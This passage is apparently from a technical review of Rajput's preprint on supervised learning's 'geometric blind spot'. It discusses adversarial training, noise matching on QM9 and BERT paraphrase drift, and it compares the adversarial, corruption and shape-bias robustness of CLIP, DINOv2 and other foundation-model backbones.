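Rajput claims in Corollary 4 that adversarial training cannot remove the sensitivity described by his theorem, and that it shifts sensitivity from the attacked direction into others. The theorem concerns the predictor with the lowest squared error on clean inputs, which is the average label given the input (the conditional mean). This predictor depends on any nuisance that directly influences the label. In the corollary's proof, Rajput applies the same reasoning to adversarial training, arguing that the trained network must still respond to the nuisance because ignoring it would raise the error by $\rho^2$.

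This step is invalid because adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss, and the conditional mean need not minimise that loss. The regression with 100 weak nuisances is a counterexample among linear predictors, since adversarial training gave every nuisance a weight of exactly zero. It is also a case of Rajput's own model, where $\rho$, the Euclidean length of the 100 coefficients, is 0.3. Adversarial training drops the nuisances because doing so lowers the worst-case error, even though it adds $\rho^2$ to the clean error.

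The claim about shifted sensitivity has a separate problem. According to its proof, suppressing the attacked direction leaves the Jacobian close to rank one, which would mean that the representation responds to only one input direction. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input dimensions, so suppressing one direction leaves 3,071 to which the network can still respond. Roth and colleagues' result suggests the opposite tendency, since penalizing the Jacobian's largest stretch should make its stretches more equal.

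The estimated Jacobian norm also fell under adversarial training, from 34.58 to 2.91, so the experiment did not show sensitivity merely moving to other directions. The norm was lower than under matching, which penalises total sensitivity directly. Some of the fall could reflect a representation that is smaller in scale, which a decoder can offset with larger weights. Rajput found that the decoder's Lipschitz constant was nearly identical under standard and matched training, but he does not report it for the adversarially trained network.

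In the first version of the preprint, Rajput also claimed that matching produced a "genuinely isotropic" Jacobian, one that responds equally to every direction, while adversarial training produced one that was nearly rank one. Rajput withdrew this claim in the revision. It was based on dividing the Jacobian norm by TDI, which reportedly gave about 2.1 for adversarial training and 12.8 for matching, though the figures in the table give 8.9 for matching. Neither quantity measures sensitivity in a single direction, so their ratio cannot show how evenly sensitivity is spread. Rajput's reasoning would also have made standard training the most isotropic of the three, with a ratio of about 32.

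Corollary 4 is now only an observation about one small transformer, in which adversarial training reduced the Jacobian norm but made the layout of clean images worse. The revision proves the theorem only for the linear-Gaussian case and presents its results for deep networks as empirical.

### When noise removes the signal

Rajput's molecular task shows what can go wrong when the noise covers directions that matter for the prediction. The networks predicted quantum properties of small molecules in QM9, a standard dataset, from the types and three-dimensional positions of their atoms. Rajput first added Gaussian noise to the positions. The mean absolute error on clean molecules was 61.9 for the network without matching and 45.3 with it, while virtual adversarial training reached 32.8. The distances between atoms help determine the properties, so the noise changed the signal but not the label.

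He then moved the noise to the numerical codes for atom and bond types. The error fell to 23.7 without matching and 22.0 with it, compared with 26.9 for virtual adversarial training. Rajput calls the case a confirmation of his theory's boundary conditions, but he acknowledges that he moved the noise because the first attempt had failed on the same metrics. The result therefore doesn't independently test whether the theory can identify the right directions in advance. *The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026), a companion preprint, lists a trade-off between clean and robust performance on QM9 among the cases where matching should struggle.

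Rajput's account requires the type codes to be a nuisance, which is also doubtful, because replacing a carbon atom with nitrogen changes a molecule's properties. A little noise on the code is harmless simply because the network can still tell which atom the code stands for. Whether noise is safe thus depends on its size as well as its direction. As with the perturbation set in adversarial training, the noise must leave the correct answer unchanged.

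Positions do contain some safe directions. Moving every atom by the same amount changes the coordinates but not the distances between atoms, so properties such as energy stay the same. Noise of this kind is perfectly correlated between atoms, so its covariance cannot be $\Sigma=\sigma^2I$. If we know which changes don't affect the answer, we can choose a covariance that covers only those changes. Equal noise in every direction is a fallback for when we don't know, and it penalises sensitivity in every direction, including the response to the signal.

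## Evidence from foundation-model backbones

Most of the networks described so far learned from between 50,000 and 1.3 million labelled images. Developers of foundation models train one network on a much larger or broader collection, and other people reuse its backbone for tasks such as classification and search. Many of these backbones are pretrained without class labels. If rewarding a network for predicting labels makes it fragile, these backbones should be less fragile than ImageNet classifiers. However, they also tend to be larger and to learn from more varied images, so a lower error rate alone would not show which difference caused it.

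### What the training objectives reward

A label-supervised backbone, such as a vision transformer (ViT) trained on ImageNet, minimises the usual classification loss, which it can lower by using any pattern that helps predict a label.

Image-text models learn from pictures and their captions. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. In a batch of $N$ pairs, let $u_i$ be the representation of image $i$ and $v_j$ that of caption $j$, both scaled to length 1. The image half of the loss is

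$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss penalises near misses. The loss falls as each image moves closer to its own caption than to the others, and the text half does the same with images and captions swapped. SigLIP, a later model from Google, makes a separate yes-or-no decision for every combination of image and caption.

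CLIP is trained to match pictures with their captions, which describe more than the main object. If a caption is "a dog in the snow", the snow helps CLIP match it with the right picture, even though an animal classifier should ignore that background. Text in the picture can also help, because captions often repeat it.

DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, both from Meta, learn from images alone. A student network sees one crop of a picture and learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network for another crop of the same picture. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's. The student also predicts the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. This objective rewards encoding whatever the crops share, which includes the object but could also include a ripple left by the camera, unless augmentation removes it.

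None of these objectives has a term for adversarial robustness, and all three can reward a network for using fragile patterns. Rajput's theorem covers only a linear-Gaussian model trained with labels, but part of its reasoning also applies here. To predict captions or the content of other crops as well as possible, a network has to use every pattern that adds information about them. Removing class labels changes which patterns are informative.

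Researchers also often reintroduce labels after pretraining. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a cat", which researchers call zero-shot classification. But DINOv2 has no text encoder, so researchers usually fit a linear classifier to its frozen representation using labelled images. Such a classifier can add the bias toward high-variance features that Holstege and colleagues describe. If the background varies more than the object in the representation, the classifier may rely on the background even if the backbone represents both well.

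Whitening the representation counters this preference. In the synthetic model of Holstege and colleagues, it reduces the spurious feature's influence to about 2% of the real feature's. A poor result from a frozen backbone can therefore be partly due to the classifier on top of it.

### The vision backbone Rajput tested

In the first version of his preprint *Supervised Learning Has a Necessary Geometric Blind Spot*, Rajput (2026) reported results for "ImageNet ViT-B/16 backbones used by CLIP, DINO, and SAM". (SAM outlines objects in pictures.) ViT-B/16 is an architecture, a transformer with 12 blocks that divides a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Versions of all three models use it, but each has weights learned from different data and with a different objective. Rajput tested weights pretrained on ImageNet, so his result is about a label-supervised backbone and does not measure CLIP,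 DINO or SAM.

A backbone's weights matter a great deal, even when the architecture is the same. In the visual anagram test of Doshi and colleagues, a ViT-B/16 with SigLIP weights scored more than three times as high as one with supervised weights.

Rajput measured the backbone with TDI, his score for how loosely a network groups the images of each class. On 100 ImageNet classes with 50 images each, the pretrained network scored 1.230. After he fine-tuned it for 24 epochs with Gaussian matching, keeping eight of the 12 blocks frozen, the score fell 23.9% to 0.936. In an earlier evaluation on all 1,000 classes, it fell 12.9%. Rajput attributes the difference to the smaller variety of classes in the subset, so the 23.9% figure is a poor estimate of the effect on all of ImageNet.

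Neither figure isolates the effect of matching, because the comparison doesn't include a network fine-tuned for the same time without matching. Further training on labels could tighten the classes by itself. In Rajput's CIFAR-10 experiment, which included such a control, the matching term lowered TDI but added little accuracy under noise. The ImageNet result may follow the same pattern, but confirming this would require the same control.

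Rajput also reports that distances within classes grew by 64% and interprets this as the classes moving apart, but distances within a class don't measure the separation between classes. If TDI is the ratio his revision describes, the distance between class centres must have grown even more, by a factor of about 2.2. Much of the change would then be a general expansion of the representation, which a decoder can offset with smaller weights.

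The pretrained network's TDI score of 1.230 is higher than the 1.093 of Rajput's small CIFAR-10 transformer, but this also does not show that scale fails to reduce sensitivity. The two networks classify different images into different numbers of classes, and TDI does not measure sensitivity.

### The language models and the direction of the ratio

For language, Rajput compared three versions of BERT, a family of text encoders that learn by predicting hidden words. He measured how far the representation moves when a sentence is replaced by a paraphrase, divided by how far it moves when the replacement is not a paraphrase. The ratio fell with model size, from 0.860 for DistilBERT (66 million parameters) to 0.765 for BERT-base (110 million) and 0.742 for BERT-large (340 million).

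Paraphrase drift is the numerator of the ratio, so a ratio of 0.742 means that a paraphrase moves the representation about three-quarters as far as a sentence with another meaning. The larger models were less sensitive to wording relative to meaning. The first version of the preprint mistakenly took a ratio below 1 to mean more sensitivity to wording than to meaning, and described the trend as a blind spot that "worsens monotonically" with size. The trend is also weak evidence about size, since it rests on three models, and DistilBERT learned partly by imitating a larger BERT model.

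Rajput then fine-tuned BERT-base to classify the sentiment of film reviews in the standard SST-2 dataset. The last column of the table shows the drift for non-paraphrases, calculated by dividing the paraphrase drift by the ratio. This assumes that Rajput calculated the paraphrase drift and the ratio from the same sentences.

| BERT-base | Paraphrase drift | Ratio | Implied non-paraphrase drift |
|---|---|---|---|
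| Pretrained | 0.0244 | 0.765 | 0.032 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.0375 | 0.681 | 0.055 |
| Matched fine-tuning | 0.0033 | 0.633 | 0.005 |

Standard fine-tuning increased paraphrase drift by 54%, which Rajput presents as evidence that training on labels amplifies the blind spot. But the implied drift for non-paraphrases grew by about 73%, so fine-tuning made the representation more sensitive to changes in general, and most of all to changes of meaning.

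Matching cut paraphrase drift by about 91% relative to standard fine-tuning, but it cut the implied response to other sentences by almost the same percentage. The ratio is a better measure of how selectively matching worked, and it fell only slightly, from 0.681 to 0.633. Accuracy dropped by only 0.69 points, which is possible because a classifier can magnify small differences. The first version's interpretation also contradicts its own conclusion, because if a lower ratio meant a worse blind spot, matching would have produced the worst of the three models.

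These results do not test the theorem, whichever way the ratio is read. The theorem requires direct influence, whereas Rajput assumes screening, in which sentence length, punctuation and style predict sentiment but add almost nothing once the meaning is known. In the revision, Rajput therefore calls the comparison a "screening-scoped language diagnostic".

### Attacks on CLIP and what it costs to resist them

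Image encoders trained at scale on captioned images are still not robust to adversarial perturbations. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, whose image encoder has about 300 million parameters. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.9% to 0.0% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255, half the budget that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, so a lack of images is unlikely to fully explain this vulnerability.

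The best-known remedies continue training the image encoder on attacked ImageNet pictures. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) introduced TeCoA in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. It trains the encoder to match each attacked picture with the text for its correct class, so it needs ImageNet labels. FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, needs none. It minimises

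$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the original CLIP encoder, which stays fixed, and $\phi$ is the copy in training. Like Rajput's matching term, this penalises movement of the representation, but it uses the worst perturbation rather than a random one. The fixed target also discourages the encoder from reducing its sensitivity by shrinking or discarding what CLIP had learned.

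The table gives the results of Schlarmann and colleagues for encoders fine-tuned with a budget of 2/255. The last two columns are averages over 13 other datasets, which neither method used for fine-tuning.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 80.2% | 62.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% |
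| FARE | 74.2% | 46.1% | 67.0% | 43.1% |

TeCoA improved clean accuracy on ImageNet because it trained on ImageNet's labels, but its clean accuracy fell 13 points on other datasets. FARE lost about 6 points on those datasets with nearly the same robustness. More than half of TeCoA's loss was therefore avoidable, and came from fitting the encoder to ImageNet's classes rather than from robustness. Evaluating the two methods only on ImageNet would have missed this loss.

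Later methods have improved on FARE. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet with attacks on images and on class descriptions at several levels of generality, such as "dog" and "animal". It reports a mean gain in robustness of 6.4% over FARE across ImageNet and 14 other datasets. That comparison limits perturbations to 1/255 and uses a 20-step projected gradient descent attack, so its robust accuracies are not comparable with those in the table, and a stronger attack might lower them.

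An image-text model can be attacked through its class descriptions as well as its images, so making only the image encoder robust leaves it vulnerable to attacks on the text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder on perturbed text with a method called LEAF. In the paper's additional text-classification tests, accuracy on attacked text rose by more than 9.9 points for every model and dataset.

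Resistance to small pixel changes does not make a model more accurate on images that are difficult for other reasons. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested CLIP, a robust version of CLIP and other models on such images without attacking their pixels. The robust version scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, and 31.6% on RTA-100, whose photographs show objects with a misleading word attached. Both scores were lower than the original CLIP's. Ordinary CLIP did poorly on images that a language-guided method had made difficult, with an accuracy of 38.25%. SigLIP2, a newer image-text model, did better in nearly every test. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* suggests its training data as a possible reason, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the data from that of other differences between the models.

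Misleading words are an example of a nuisance created by the training objective. A network trained only on ImageNet labels gains little from learning to read text in images. CLIP's objective rewards reading, so a misleading handwritten label on an apple can cause it to predict something other than "apple".

The contrastive CIFAR-10 networks of Li and colleagues were also easy to attack, but they provide only indirect evidence about self-supervised encoders like DINOv2, because they were far smaller and learned from far fewer images.

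### Corrupted images and unfamiliar pictures

Larger backbones are more robust to image corruption. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) fitted linear classifiers to frozen backbones and tested them on ImageNet-C. The mean corruption error (mCE, on which AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better) fell with size, from about 54 for the smallest network to about 43, 32 and 28 for the three larger ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.7. The largest network, with 1.1 billion parameters, did much better than a large open version of CLIP, which scored about 45.

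All four DINOv2 networks derive from the same 142 million images, so more data cannot explain the improvement from the smallest to the largest. However, the three smaller networks were trained to imitate the largest one, and part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy on clean images. The two largest networks are the most informative pair because their clean accuracy is almost the same, yet the larger one's mCE is about 3 points lower.

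CLIP became known for its accuracy on a different kind of shift, where the images are uncorrupted but differ in source or style. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, compared zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both were 76.2% accurate on ImageNet. On sketches of the same classes, CLIP reached 60.2% and the ResNet 25.2%. On ImageNet-A the figures were 77.1% and 2.7%, but this gap exaggerates CLIP's advantage because the dataset consists of photographs that a similar ResNet misclassified.

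In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, language supervision during training, the use of language at test time, and the contrastive loss. In the most direct experiment, they recovered the original Flickr text for about 460,000 ImageNet photographs and trained CLIP on those pairs. The resulting models were no more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers with similar accuracy. Fang and colleagues conclude that a more diverse training distribution is the main cause and that the other four factors contribute little or nothing.

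This comparison is unusually good evidence about the training objective because it changes the form of supervision while keeping the source of the images the same. It covers shifts such as sketches and new photographs, but not small adversarial perturbations. The captions were ordinary web text, so longer and more accurate descriptions might have a different effect.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP is accurate simply because its diverse training set already contains pictures like those in the test. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, they removed pictures from LAION, a large public collection of image-text pairs, until the remaining ones were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training images are. CLIP's accuracy fell but stayed high, so close matches were not enough to explain it.

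Removing the closest matches to a test sketch still leaves other sketches in the training data. A follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), therefore separated natural photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions, and trained CLIP on the photographs alone. It found that a significant part of CLIP's performance on renditions came from training on renditions. Together, the two studies suggest that to perform well on a picture, CLIP needs to have seen others in the same general style, but not near copies. For a classifier that fails on statues of cats, adding pictures of statues may help more than changing the loss.

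Broad data can also teach a model new correlations. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) collected photographs of animals against common and uncommon backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. CLIP models with different architectures and training data lost more accuracy on the uncommon backgrounds than ImageNet classifiers did. The paper selected the photographs using CLIP's errors, which favours the ImageNet classifiers just as ImageNet-A favours CLIP. Even so, the result shows that CLIP's advantage on sketches does not extend to every spurious feature.

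### Shape bias in very large models

Very large models classify images by shape much more often than the ImageNet networks in which Geirhos and colleagues discovered texture bias. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) reported that a transformer trained on billions of labelled images had a shape bias of 87% on the cue-conflict pictures, compared with about 96% for people and 22% for the original ResNet-50. Training on labels therefore does not always produce a texture bias, but the result does not show whether size or data made the difference.

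Generative classifiers have shown an even stronger shape bias. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned image generators into classifiers by testing which class description best helps the generator remove noise from a picture. Imagen, a diffusion model from Google, had a shape bias of 99%, above the human figure. The noise may explain much of this, because it hides fine texture before it hides outlines. When they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on pictures with similar noise, its shape bias rose from about a fifth to more than three-quarters. A supervised network of modest size can thus gain most of this shape bias without generative training or greater scale.

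In vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, shape bias also depends on the prompt. In *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues moved shape bias between 49% and 72% by changing only the prompt's wording. Since the weights and images stayed the same, these models evidently represent both shape and texture and can give priority to either.

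All of these scores are ratios, which Kim and colleagues warn can rise because a model has become worse at recognising texture. The anagram scores of Doshi and colleagues avoid that problem. DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, another image-text model, had the highest scores among the 86 networks, and the best of them came close to human performance. DINOv2-B/14 scored 61.11%, with an ImageNet accuracy of 84.1%.

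DINOv2-B/14's score fell sharply when Doshi and colleagues let each patch attend only to nearby patches. The same limit disrupted the supervised ViT-B/16 much less. Networks with higher anagram scores tended to be more robust to noise and less dependent on the background. This is a correlation across models that differ in many ways, but it suggests that better use of shape can accompany other improvements at this scale, as it did in the networks that Lu and colleagues trained on images of gradually improving quality.

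### Comparisons that hold the data fixed

Scale has therefore reduced two of the three failures. Large backbones make far fewer errors on corrupted images, and the best use shape much better than standard ImageNet networks. Adversarial vulnerability remains. A perturbation of 2/255 reduced CLIP's accuracy to zero, and the encoders that resist such attacks do so because of adversarial fine-tuning. If one sensitivity caused all three failures and scale had reduced it, adversarial robustness should have improved too.

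It is harder to tell what the objective contributed to the two improvements. The supervised ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP network in the anagram test have the same architecture and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, so neither factor explains the large gap between their scores. But SigLIP also learned from billions of web images, probably including many in the painted style of the anagrams. DINOv2 differs from both networks in training data and patch size. Many of its training images were chosen for their similarity to curated datasets such as ImageNet, so human decisions about categories influenced its training even though the loss used no labels.

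Smaller experiments isolate the training objective, and in each its effect on robustness was modest. Fang and colleagues found that training with captions on ImageNet photographs added little robustness. Hermann and colleagues found that contrastive training gave no higher shape bias than supervised training with the same augmentations. Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 encoders with and without labels, and both kinds were easy to attack.

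These experiments might miss an effect that appears only with large networks and large datasets. Testing for it would require training the same large transformer three times, once with class labels, once with captions and once with images alone, using the same hundreds of millions of images and the same augmentations. The three backbones would then have to be tested on the same attacks, corruptions and anagrams, with classifiers fitted in the same way.
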